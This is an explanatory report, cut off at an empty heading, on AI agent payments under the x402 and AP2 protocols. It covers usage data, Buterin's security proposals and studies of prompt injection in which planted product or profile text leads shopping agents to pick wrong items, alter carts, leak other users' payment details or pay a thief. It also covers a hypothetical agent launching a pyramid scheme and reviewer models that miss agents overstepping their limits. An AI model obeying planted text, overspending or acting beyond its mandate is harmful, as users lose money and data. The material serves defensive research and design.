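This comes to $6.10 on a $200 flight, or about 3%, but just over 30 cents on a five-cent search, six times the price. The fee is larger than any payment below about 31 cents. On Base, the network fee for a typical payment is a small fraction of a cent, and the facilitator usually covers it.

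Even so, an agent that uses the same seller repeatedly can avoid most of the card fee by paying in advance. A $20 card payment carries a $0.88 fee. If the $20 buys 400 searches at five cents each, the fee is 0.22 cents per search. Many people already pay for AI services this way. But the agent needs an account with each seller and may leave unused money in it.

Crypto's advantage is in paying a few cents to a seller that the agent has just found and may never use again. The x402 payment protocol requires no account with the seller and no human approval. These features also make Buterin's warning relevant, because an agent that deals with many unfamiliar sellers reads a lot of text written by strangers.

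Visa divides the market similarly. It considers cards a good fit for consumer-sized purchases, such as flights and subscriptions, and stablecoins for small payments between programs. Visa commissioned the research behind this view and has an interest in keeping larger purchases on cards. It is also preparing in case those purchases move away from cards. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google were among the 40 members of the x402 foundation when it launched in July.

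### What the payment figures show

Coinbase launched its wallets for agents on 11 February 2026, a month before Buterin's warning, according to a report on MEXC. White quotes an announcement that agents would be able to hold funds, send payments, trade tokens and earn yield. The product was therefore meant for more than tiny payments, since trading and earning yield usually involve much larger sums than paying for a search.

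The most widely reported figures that autumn came from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. It counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) put the total across all blockchains at over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million. Answers from AI models were the largest category of purchases, followed by data and search services.

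Developers also seem to be using these wallets for ongoing work. Grigera Naón reported that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. However, a script that moves its owner's money in circles would produce the same pattern.

Other researchers tried to separate real purchases from artificial traffic. In September, Hodge (2026) published results in *Who's Actually Paying?* for TRM Labs, which also analyses blockchain data.

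| Measurement | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, all x402 payments | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, payments that left a group of linked wallets or had no known link | Same | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Jin and colleagues, all x402 payments | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
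| Hodge, all x402 payments | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, likely purchases | Same | Not given | $25.6 million |
| Hodge, likely purchases by agents | Same | Not given | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

The totals don't fully agree. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base by 23 June, and Jin and colleagues found another 11.6 million in a single month after that, but Chainalysis reported a little over 138 million by the third quarter. x402 payments carry no label on the ledger, so each team has to decide which transfers to include.

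Ling and colleagues traced the money into and out of each wallet. They found that 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money went around a closed loop. A further 63.8% took place within groups of linked wallets. One operator gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them.

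Some payments between linked wallets may be genuine. A company that holds wallets for many customers could produce a similar pattern, and Ling and colleagues say only that payments between linked wallets can't count as evidence of independent demand. The remaining 15% may also include artificial payments whose links they couldn't find. They traced only $187,861 of that 15% to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, though some of the rest may have gone to private sellers.

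Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two sources, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together made up about half the value. Hodge then looked for signs that an agent was paying, such as small amounts that varied between purchases. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value showed these signs, depending on how strict the test was. Agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

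Hodge acknowledges that these figures may be too low, because an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day looks like an ordinary script. But even if the true amount were ten times higher, it would be about $100,000 a month, less than the attacker took from Grok's wallet in one transfer.

The median payment is even smaller than the Chainalysis figures suggest. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found medians of 0.6 cents on Base and one cent on Polygon in August. The $2.6 billion in its title includes every transfer that uses the same kind of signature as x402 payments, and 88% of it went through one contract that moves money between blockchains. Two repeating loops accounted for 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents. In one, a wallet on Base paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, which a monthly invoice could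 have covered if the customer was real.

Bitquery estimates that agents on Base and Polygon moved about $57,000 in August, which is too low by its own figures. Bitquery gives the same amount for the loop on Polygon alone, and the wallet on Base spent roughly $90,000 over its 52 days.

A few larger payments make up most of the value sent through x402. In June, crypto.news reported that payments above $1 accounted for 95% of it. Most payments are too small to be worth stealing. Neither the number of payments nor their total value shows how much money the paying wallets hold, and so how much a misled agent could lose.

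### The argument that crypto makes agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels argued in July 2025 that giving agents access to crypto creates kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They are mainly concerned about what an agent could do to other people, whereas Buterin's ENS example is about what a stranger could make an agent do to its user. They base the argument on four properties of crypto:

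- No bank or government can easily block a payment or freeze an account, which they call sovereignty.
- Nobody can normally reverse a confirmed payment or change a smart contract's code.
- Addresses don't reveal who controls them.
- Smart contracts let people trade without trusting each other, because the code pays out automatically.

In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can take the contract down, so it keeps collecting money from victims even if someone shuts the agent down. Investigators may not be able to tell which agent created it. The agent could also use its profits to offer automatic payments for other crimes, and the people who accept might not know they are working for software.

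Simple mistakes are also harder to undo. A 2026 revision of the paper describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent tokens worth $450,000 when it meant to tip someone $100, though nobody had deceived it.

Armstrong presents the lack of identity checks as an advantage, while Marino and Juels consider it part of the danger. Some people in the industry see both sides. In the Bankless podcast *Haseeb Quereshi* (2 March 2026), the crypto investor said that crime is the most obvious thing an agent can do better than a human, because nobody can put an agent in jail.

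Marino and Juels acknowledge several objections. Exchanges can identify customers when they convert crypto into ordinary money, the public ledger helps investigators, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value sent through x402 was in USDC, whose issuer can freeze it, so the argument about sovereignty is weaker for today's agent payments than for an agent that holds ether.

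Another objection is that these are familiar crypto crimes, committed by agents instead of people. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate in large numbers, make mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. Their reply supports the claim that agents could make the harm much greater. It is less convincing as an argument that the harm is new, since people already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts.

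They recommend testing and safeguards rather than a ban. They want developers to test agents before giving them access to crypto, for example to see whether the agents create scams or hide where money came from. They also recommend testing agents that don't have access, since an agent might learn to use crypto by itself. For agents that do have wallets, they suggest that researchers study spending limits, wallets that also need a human's signature, reversible payments and ways to switch off harmful contracts. They also propose monitoring, and proof of human approval for unusual transactions. Buterin would probably accept much of this for large payments, but someone would need the power to reverse payments or stop contracts, and Ethereum was designed to avoid that sort of power.

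### How Buterin's view developed

On 13 September 2025, Buterin warned crypto projects against letting an AI decide who receives funding. He wrote that people would put a jailbreak and a demand for all the money "in as many places as they can", according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. He preferred an open market in which different models compete and a human jury evaluates them. This would give outsiders a reason to look for and report a model's weaknesses.

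Sreeram Kannan, who founded the crypto project EigenLayer, replied that developers would solve jailbreaks "fairly quickly". He has been partly right, since the best models now resist most known attacks, but a specially trained attacker can still get through. Kannan also doubted that a market could judge which projects deserve money, because there may never be a correct answer to check against. Another critic suggested using smart contracts to restrict what the AI could do, which is similar to the limits Buterin later recommended for wallets.

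Buterin saw a role for AI on Ethereum. Two days after his warning, the Ethereum Foundation announced a team to make the network the preferred place for AIs to settle payments and coordinate. In February 2026, Buterin set out a plan for Ethereum to serve as an economic layer for AI, where agents could pay and deal with one another.

Buterin gave his reasons in *Vitalik on Ethereum's Role in the AI Agent Era*, an interview from 18 May 2026. He argues that agents belonging to different people can cooperate either under economic rules, with rewards and penalties, or under central control. If they can pay each other, no single company has to run them all. Armstrong argues that agents need crypto because banks won't serve them, but Buterin would want an open payment system even if banks did.

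In March, ForkLog reported that Buterin expected the next generation of wallets to be closely tied to AI but would not trust a model directly with large transactions. His ENS example illustrated one reason. In September he had discussed an AI that distributes a project's money, whereas this one would handle its user's own. A public fund is more exposed because anyone can apply to it, while a personal agent may read only a few strangers' profiles a day.

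In the May interview he went further and suggested that users might not need a conventional wallet. Their AI would call a small package of carefully checked code to send coins or look up a balance. He said such packages should be secure "no matter how you use them". That is hard to reconcile with his example from March, because code that sends coins correctly will also send them to a thief unless it limits who may receive them or how much the agent may spend. Three days before the interview appeared, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, had discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems.

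By October he was using an agent for some of this work himself. In the Singapore talk, which FintecDaily published on the 8th, he said that about a month earlier he had updated his ENS record without a conventional interface for the first time. An agent on his own machine wrote the script in about five minutes. The task didn't involve a payment, so it was a modest test of the idea. He said that AI as the new user interface could prevent thefts like the one involving the wallet Safe, in which attackers took about $1.4 billion by targeting the layer between users and the blockchain. He still listed prompt injection and misread intentions as risks.

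He also predicted that within two years, conventional apps might give way to bots that publish offers on the blockchain, with each user's own bot deciding which ones to accept. This would expose agents to far more hostile material than looking up a name does, because every offer could come from a stranger and the agent would have to read it and work out what accepting it would do. A user might reasonably let such an agent compare offers but not accept expensive ones.

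On 3 November, Buterin told an audience in Hong Kong that automatic payments by AI were bound to happen. According to a record of the session, *以太坊的未来、安全与 AI* (ETHTAO, 2026), he added that Stripe is already exploring them and that banks will let agents pay within set permissions. He urged developers to ask what Ethereum can already do that Stripe still won't be able to do in six months. His answers were privacy and smart contracts. If he is right about banks, Armstrong's main argument for crypto will weaken over time.

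Over these 14 months, Buterin became more confident that people would use agents and more specific about how, but he did not become more willing to let a model control large sums alone. In September 2025 he wanted a human jury to check the AI, and in March 2026 he wanted the user to approve the transaction.

### Which payments they disagree about

Armstrong, Zhao and Buterin would all let an agent with 5 USDC in its wallet pay three cents for a search without asking anyone. Buterin would still object if the payment let others link the search to the user, and he has proposed ways to prevent that. The press reports of Armstrong's and Zhao's arguments don't mention privacy.

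Buterin was asking what an agent should be able to do alone. If an agent tried to send $2,000 to a new recipient from the account that holds the user's savings, he would want the user to see and approve the payment first. In the press quotes, Armstrong and Zhao predicted how many payments agents would make but did not say whether a person should approve payments like this one, so the quotes don't show that they disagree with Buterin.

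Armstrong and Buterin also describe the customer differently. In PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*, Armstrong says that agents "will need their own financial infrastructure". Buterin said in May, "I still think of people as being the users." The difference affects who is in control, because a person whose agent spends on their behalf can set a limit or reject a payment. No user can do this when an agent owns its money and answers to nobody, and the worries of Marino and Juels then apply in full.

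It is less clear how large a payment should be before it requires approval. In March, Buterin referred to "large" transactions and gave multi-million sums as an example, but most people never make a payment of that size. Losing 2,000 USDC would be serious for someone who has 5,000, so the limit should depend on how much the user can afford to lose. The usage figures can't show whether agents handle larger payments safely, because most recorded payments are worth a few cents or less.

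## Do agent payment protocols prove what the user wanted?

Mostly they don't. A valid x402 signature proves that someone with the right key approved a payment to a certain address, but a misled agent may have used the key. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by letting the user sign limits that the purchase must meet. In tests, though, planted product text still led agents to make the wrong purchase, even though every signature was valid. AP2's records may help a user dispute a card payment, while an x402 buyer depends on the seller for a refund.

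### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent wants market data that costs one cent. Cloudflare's *x402* describes how the agent would pay for it. The agent requests the data as it would any web page. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and lists the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the seller's address. The agent signs a payment on those terms and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment, by itself or through a facilitator, and settles it on the blockchain.

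The seller also has to deliver. In Coinbase's *How it works*, the server does the work after the facilitator verifies the payment, then asks the facilitator to settle it, and returns the result only after settlement. A seller can therefore do the work and go unpaid if settlement fails, and a buyer can pay and get nothing if the server breaks down or the seller cheats after settlement.

The signature on a USDC payment covers six fields, according to developer information from Circle, the company behind the token: the payer, the payee, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the payment is valid, and a random number that stops anyone from using the payment twice. In the x402 specification's example, the amount is one cent and the payment is valid for 65 seconds.

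The six fields don't include what the agent is buying. The web address of the purchase is sent alongside the signed part, and the specification makes it optional. The same signature would also be valid for a weather forecast at the same price from the same seller. The signature also doesn't show whether the data arrived or whether the user had asked for any.

Before settlement, the facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the payer has enough money, the amount covers the price, the time is within the window, the details match the seller's terms, and a simulated transfer succeeds. All of these checks compare the payment with the ledger or the seller's demands. If planted text sends an agent to a thief's server that charges 5,000 USDC, the payment passes every check because the thief set the price. The specification leaves budgets to the buyer's software.

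### What AP2 adds

AP2 is meant to leave a record of what the user approved. Its first version had three signed documents, called mandates. The Intent Mandate described what the user wanted, the Cart Mandate listed the goods and the final price, and the Payment Mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant, and the Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.

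Both can be "closed", referring to one particular purchase, or "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, who signs depends on whether the user is there to approve the final purchase.

| Document | What it records | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The goods and the price | Merchant | Merchant |
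| Open mandates | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay | Not needed | User |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Permission to buy these goods | User | Agent |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Permission to pay for them | User | Agent |
| Receipts | Whether the purchase and payment went through | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor |

A user who is about to board a plane might sign open mandates for red running shoes at up to $120. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. The agent later finds a pair, signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks that the shoes match the checkout it created and the user's limits. The credential provider, a wallet or similar service that holds the user's payment details, checks the payment limits before releasing a payment token. AP2's *Payment Mandate*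 lists possible limits, including a list of permitted payees, a range of amounts and a total budget.

In a dispute, someone can recompute the cryptographic hash that links the two mandates to confirm that the payment belongs to that checkout. The records show which goods the merchant offered, what the user or agent signed and what limits applied, but not why the agent chose those goods.

The table uses the word "user", but AP2's *Flow Examples* allow a variant in which the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent. The signature then proves only that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that company.

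The agent also drafts the mandates. To keep it from approving its own draft, AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, to display the draft and collect the user's consent. A misled agent could still draft limits that are far too generous, so the record reflects the user's wish only if the user reads the screen.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* call preventing prompt injection (planted text that misleads an agent) "infeasible" and treat every agent as a potential attacker, so the limits are there to cap the damage. But the design still relies on the agent's good behaviour in one place. Agents are forbidden to use one open mandate for several purchases, yet companies that handle the payment "MAY" reject the extra ones but don't have to. A wallet or bank that wants this protection should make the rejection compulsory.

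### Planted text in a shop

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Gupta tested a shopping system they had built to AP2's first version (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026). Its four agents all ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of 30 trials, the task was to find outdoor basketball shoes.

With ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an unsuitable product first in ten trials. In another ten, the researchers planted text in one product's description telling the agent to favour it, and the agent ranked that product first every time. In six of those ten, the product clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as the brand. In the other four, it partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the planted text mattered.

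The last ten trials tested a different attack, in which a dishonest customer typed requests for other people's stored data. The system exposed another user's data in two trials and made a partial attempt in three more. Unlike the attack in Buterin's example, this one needs no planted text.

Each attack was tried only ten times, so the success rates are rough. The results are compatible with a true rate as low as 72% for the ranking attack and anywhere from about 6% to 51% for the data attack. Even when the agent ranks a product first, the user still approves the cart in this version of the process, and could refuse if they remembered asking for another brand.

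Louck and colleagues followed up in September with a larger study on Google's sample code for AP2 v0.2. They wrote that the January study had no control trials, though that study reports ten. In all of their attacks, the user was honest and a dishonest merchant placed the attack in its product text.

| What the planted text did | Model | Success with no added defence | With the researchers' defence |
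|---|---|---|---|
| Made the agent fetch another user's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | Blocked |
| Altered the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | Blocked |
| Made a false claim that favoured a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73%) | Allowed, but the user has to confirm |

These rates are for a persistent attacker. The researchers rewrote the first attack twice, and its success rate against the same model rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%. Both models are also small and cheap. The false claim worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41% of trials and on Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Opus 5 tended to check with the merchant whether the cheaper product was really unavailable, or to suggest a third option.

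Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when someone pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials with the sentence removed from the page. A shopper who tests an assistant by pasting in a suspicious product description may therefore trust it more than they should.

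### Tying the signature to the decision

AP2's signatures show that nobody changed the cart after the merchant and the user or agent approved it. The defence that Louck and colleagues built, called A-VIP, also compares the cart with what the agent saw in the shop and what the user asked for. It has three main parts:

- The agent can no longer choose whose payment details to fetch. It receives a single-use token tied to the user's login, the cart and the merchant.
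- When the shop displays its products, the software saves each product's price. It later rejects the cart if an item wasn't on display, a price has changed, the quantity is larger than the user requested, or the total isn't the sum of the lines. It also rejects a payment to anyone other than the merchant that displayed the product.
- If the user has set no budget and the agent picks something dearer than the cheapest product that fits the request, the user has to confirm.

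The first two parts compare identities and numbers, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker. In the tests, they blocked the first two attacks and rejected no honest purchases. A full check takes about 20 milliseconds of computing time and needs no extra call to a language model.

A-VIP also scans merchants' text for planted instructions, but this worked much less well. In one stress test, the scanner wrongly flagged 12% of honest texts. When other language models reworded the planted instructions to get past it, 79% of those meant to alter the cart succeeded. The researchers therefore treat the scanner as a secondary defense.

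The numerical checks rejected none of 68 carts in which the false claim about stock had worked, because each cart contained a real product at its real price. The confirmation rule caught all 68, since the promoted product always cost more. It also interrupted honest shopping in 16 of 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice. Those 16 were all the requests that didn't specify a budget.

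Louck and colleagues conclude that setting a budget removes the interruptions without reducing protection, but this seems to overstate the protection. If a user signs a budget of $200, the rule triggers no confirmation, and a false claim that the $90 pair is out of stock can still lead the agent to buy a $190 pair. A dishonest merchant can also promote a bad product that happens to be the cheapest, or bundle an unwanted accessory into a single product. When a confirmation does appear, the user may approve it without reading it.

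AP2 already offered much of the protection. The sample agent that the researchers attacked left its limits empty, but another sample agent from Google fills them in. When the researchers applied such limits to attacks that had succeeded on 27 models, a list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated ones. The ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an extra item because those attacks left the total unchanged. A developer who uses AP2 should at least fill in the payees and the ceiling, which stop the attacks that most resemble Buterin's.

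Google accepted the leak of payment details as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The attack still worked on the current sample code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Other weak points

The April 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues divides agent-to-agent blockchain payments into four stages: discovery, authorization, execution and accounting. The attacks on AP2 mostly happen when an agent reads a merchant's text, but the survey finds weaknesses in all four.

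In discovery, the agent looks for someone to pay. A thief can set up a fake service under a slightly misspelled web address or publish a false description of an agent. An agent that is fooled creates a valid payment to the wrong party, and every later step records it accurately. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that manipulates the agent's choice of server.

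Authorization usually covers one payment at a time. An agent with a limit of 50 USDC per payment can still lose 5,000 USDC in 100 payments, and several colluding agents can split a forbidden purchase so that each part looks acceptable. A total budget such as AP2's addresses the first problem if someone tracks the total spent. A mandate to buy shoes, signed on Monday, may also still be valid on Thursday, when the user no longer wants them, so AP2 recommends setting mandates to expire as soon as the task allows.

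Execution covers settlement and delivery, and a payment can settle without the service being delivered. A seller can also go unpaid if it grants access before settlement is final and the payment then fails, which is one of the five attacks on x402. Another attack reuses an old payment. The researchers sent more than 25,000 payment requests, mostly on test networks, and checked the results on four live services. They reported the flaws to Coinbase and recommended, among other fixes, tying each payment to what it buys.

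*A402*, the proposal for payment channels, would go further by making a payment final only when the seller releases a secret that depends on having done the work. Zhang and colleagues consider that this ties payment more closely to the work, but note that the parties may still disagree about when a multi-step job is complete.

In accounting, the ledger proves that a transfer happened, but the agent's reasons and the seller's delivery are recorded, if at all, in separate logs. The survey suggests one shared record that nobody can alter. It would start with the user's intent and add an entry at each stage. That would make disputes easier to settle, but it would also collect in one place the information that private payments are meant to hide.

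*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines several protocols and reaches a similar diagnosis. According to the paper, different parties may handle authorization, payment and delivery at different times, and failures of this type also occur in older payment systems. Agents make these failures more serious because nobody may be watching when payment and delivery don't match.

### Would a signed limit have saved the 5,000 USDC?

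In the ENS example, planted text causes the agent to send 5,000 USDC to a thief instead of 10 USDC to Alice. x402 would not help, because it does not check the payment against the user's request.

A signed limit could help. Suppose that before the agent looks anything up, the user signs a mandate that allows one payment of at most 10 USDC to Alice's address. If the agent then reads the profile and tries to pay the thief, whoever checks the mandate refuses because the payee is wrong and the amount is 500 times the limit. This works even if the attack fools the model, because the user signed the mandate before the attack and the agent can't change it.

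This works only if ordinary code fetches Alice's address, since an agent that had read the planted text could put the thief's address in the mandate. The user also has to notice if the draft contains the wrong address or amount, and somebody other than the recipient has to enforce the limit. AP2 gives part of this job to the merchant, but here the "merchant" is the thief, so the protection depends on the credential provider. If the agent can sign transfers directly with the wallet's key, it can avoid the limit by skipping AP2, unless the wallet itself enforces the limit.

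Some requests are also too vague for a narrow limit. If the user asks the agent to hire a good designer for up to 500 USDC, the payee is unknown in advance, and someone can win the job by lying about their work in a profile. The mandate would then cap the loss at 500 USDC but still record the payment as approved. Limits work very well for protecting the other 4,990 USDC in the first case, but they are much worse at ensuring that an open-ended purchase is the one the user would have chosen.

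### Who pays for a mistake?

A card payment can be reversed after a dispute, and AP2's mandates are designed to serve as evidence. The first version of AP2 lists several kinds of dispute and the records relevant to them. The table compares those records with the ones an x402 payment leaves, and adds the case of a false claim.

| What went wrong | What AP2's records show | What an x402 payment shows |
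|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong item and the user approved it | The user's signature on the wrong item | A valid transfer |
| The agent bought something outside the user's limits | A mismatch between the limits and the purchase | A valid transfer |
| The merchant didn't deliver | A valid order and payment, with no proof of delivery | A valid transfer |
| A false claim steered the agent to a dearer item within the limits | Nothing unusual | A valid transfer |

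The signed cart in the first row is good evidence for the merchant, and AP2's designers say merchants can use mandates to defend themselves in disputes. A user who approves a cart without reading it could be in a worse position than one who never signed anything. The second row favours the user, but only if the limits were narrow enough for the purchase to break them.

AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss. Its first version presents the list of disputes as guidance and leaves liability to each payment network's own contracts. Version 0.2 excludes dispute handling from its scope. The designers want a user, merchant or bank to be responsible in most cases, and the agent only if it got a crucial decision wrong. A misled agent seems to fit that exception, but an agent has no money of its own, and AP2 doesn't specify whether the agent's developer would have to repay the loss.

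Existing law doesn't clearly cover agent payments either. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. The Act counts a use as unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A user who gave an agent the card has given it some authority, so a bank could argue that the cap doesn't apply when planted text misleads the agent. The user could reply that the authority covered only a $120 pair of shoes, and a signed limit would make that argument much stronger.

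With x402, a user who proves they didn't want a payment may still not get the money back, because standard payments are irreversible. The x402 documentation describes two remedies. The seller can send a refund voluntarily, or a future version could hold the money in escrow until certain conditions are met. An honest seller whose server failed may well refund a few cents, but a thief won't return 5,000 USDC. The user can then only hope that the stablecoin's issuer freezes the money in time.

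AP2 is also meant to work with x402, so a user could attach signed limits to a crypto payment. Before the payment, the limits would be just as useful as with a card, because a credential provider can still refuse it. Afterwards, they would prove that the agent had exceeded its authority, which might support a claim against the agent's provider, but no card network could reverse the transfer. This hardly matters for a one-cent search, but for a purchase of several hundred dollars from an unfamiliar seller, a card is the safer choice for most users, despite the higher fee.

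## Should a person approve each large payment?

A person should approve each large payment, but that approval is a weak safeguard by itself. Buterin raised the question in March 2026 and answered it in April. He would let an agent spend up to about $100 a day alone and require both the user and a model to approve riskier payments. The evidence favours requiring both. In one test, 1,053 people reviewing an AI agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, while a model caught 89%. In February 2025, signers at the exchange Bybit approved a transaction that cost it more than $1.4 billion because their screens showed a harmless one.

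### Closing the gap between intent and outcome

On 22 February 2026, Buterin wrote on X that the goal of security is to minimize the gap between what a user intends and what the system does, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for Transaction Simulation to Enhance Crypto Wallet Security* (2026). He defined user experience the same way, but said security focuses on extreme cases, especially those involving an attacker. By this definition, mistyping an address and having an agent follow a stranger's instructions are the same kind of failure.

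Software has no direct access to what the user wants. EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent* gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob 1 ether. The wallet receives only an address, and can't verify that the user copied it correctly or that Bob still holds its key. Buterin concluded that perfect security is impossible because a user's intentions are complicated and even the user can't easily access them.

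His remedy is redundancy, in which the user expresses the same intention in several overlapping ways and the system acts only when they agree. When the user with 5,000 USDC asks an agent to send 10 USDC to alice.eth, the request names the recipient and the amount. A spending limit the user set last month implies that large transfers are unusual, and a preview lets the user cancel the payment. A transfer of 5,000 USDC to a thief conflicts with all of these, so planted text that misleads the agent isn't enough to make the transfer go through.

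A language model can provide another signal. Buterin called an LLM a "shadow" of human common sense, and suggested that a model tuned to one user could identify what is normal for that person. EtherWorld reports that he would not rely on it alone. The model would need a record of the user's payments, which is a good reason to run it on the user's own machine. It would probably also flag honest but unusual payments, such as a deposit on a flat.

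### The March workflow

About two weeks later, Buterin applied this idea to AI wallets. In his plan, the AI proposes a large payment and the user confirms it after seeing a simulation. U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Issues Pros and Cons of AI Integration in Ethereum Wallets* (2026) quotes him as saying the simulation would run on a "local light client", a program that checks blockchain data without storing the whole ledger. Because it runs on the user's machine, the preview doesn't depend on a company's server or on the agent's account of what it is doing.

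In the ENS example, the light client would run the agent's draft on a copy of the ledger's current state and show that the user's balance would fall by 5,000 USDC. A user who had asked to send 10 would have a good chance of noticing. Wallets can also decode a transaction, translating its raw data into a sentence that names the token, amount and recipient. The Ethereum Foundation's *Trillion Dollar Security* (2025) describes both methods and notes that some wallets already offered them.

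A preview is less useful when only the recipient is wrong. If the agent replaces Alice's address but leaves the amount at 10 USDC, the preview looks right unless the user compares the address's 40 digits. Similarly, a simulated deposit into the fake bridge in Ghosh's tests looked like a deposit into a real one.

According to CryptoPotato, Ethereum developer Andrey Petrov suggested having an AI try to rebuild the transaction independently from the user's stated intention, and treating any difference between the two versions as a reason to stop. The AI would look up alice.eth again, which would expose the changed address. The check would still miss the problem if both versions relied on the same false entry in the user's contacts.

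### The $100 allowance

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin wrote that letting $100 a day bypass human confirmation is reasonable if the aim is to avoid large losses. TheCCPress' headline, *Vitalik Buterin Urges $10 Cap on AI Crypto Wallet Transactions*, gives the wrong figure, but the article itself says $100. Buterin also mentioned a stricter option, a hardware wallet, which is a separate device that holds the key. In its most paranoid setting, the user must confirm every transaction.

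The allowance caps the loss per day, not the total. If L is the daily limit and d is the number of days before the user notices, a thief can take up to

L × d

With a $100 daily limit, an unnoticed thief can take $3,000 in 30 days and all of the user's 5,000 USDC in 50 days. If the user checks the account every week, the thief gets at most about $700. This protection depends on the user reading a record of payments. The record should come from the wallet, because a misled agent may leave the theft out of its report. A $10 daily limit would reduce the 30-day loss to $300, but the user would have to confirm many ordinary purchases.

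Buterin offered no formula for adjusting the limit to the user's savings. For someone with 5,000 USDC, a $100 daily limit is 2% of their savings, which seems generous without a monthly cap.

MetaMask's wallet for agents has a similar rule, with a limit that the owner chooses. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the wallet adds up what has left it in the past 24 hours and asks for the owner's approval when a transaction would push the total over the limit. This rolling count is better than one that resets at midnight, which would let a thief facing a $100 limit take $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after.

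### Why both the person and the model must agree

Buterin proposed a new kind of "two-factor confirmation" for risky actions, in which the two factors are the human and the LLM. People are absent-minded, fall for tricks and don't study databases of past scams. Models make mistakes too, and attackers can design text to fool them. He hopes the two fail in different ways, so that requiring both is much safer than relying on either alone.

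Buterin already used a similar approval step for messages. A program he wrote lets his agent read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but he has to confirm any message to someone else. When he tested it by asking for a scam email, the model refused the first time and, the second time, warned him to reconsider. So a model can also stop a person from doing something harmful, which would help if a scammer had persuaded the user to make the payment.

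Suppose a person misses 10% of bad payments and a model misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

If a model misses 50 of 1,000 bad payments and a person catches 45 of those, five go through. If the person misses the same 50, they all go through. The number of bad payments that go through can therefore differ tenfold, even when each reviewer's own error rate stays the same, depending on whether the two make the same mistakes.

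One reason the person and the reviewing model can make the same mistake is that both may read only the agent's description of the payment, which can be false. For example, planted text might claim that Alice has moved to a new account, and the agent might then describe the payment as "10 USDC to Alice at her new address". Shared mistakes are more likely if the agent reviews its own payment, because the planted text has already misled it. A person who sees a label such as "checked by AI" may also look less carefully, which would raise the 10%.

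Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that avoids part of this problem. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions proposed by Claude Code, a coding agent, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This keeps planted text and persuasive excuses from reaching the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer can't trace where a detail came from, so a payment reviewer built this way would have to look up Alice's address itself.

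Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake if the user had approved a similar payment the week before.

Buterin would let the user override the model, but only with much more friction or a delay. If overriding it took one click, the rule would amount to human confirmation alone. A delay also gives a user time to think when a scammer is rushing them. But an honest user may have to wait when the model wrongly rejects an urgent payment.

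### How well people review requests

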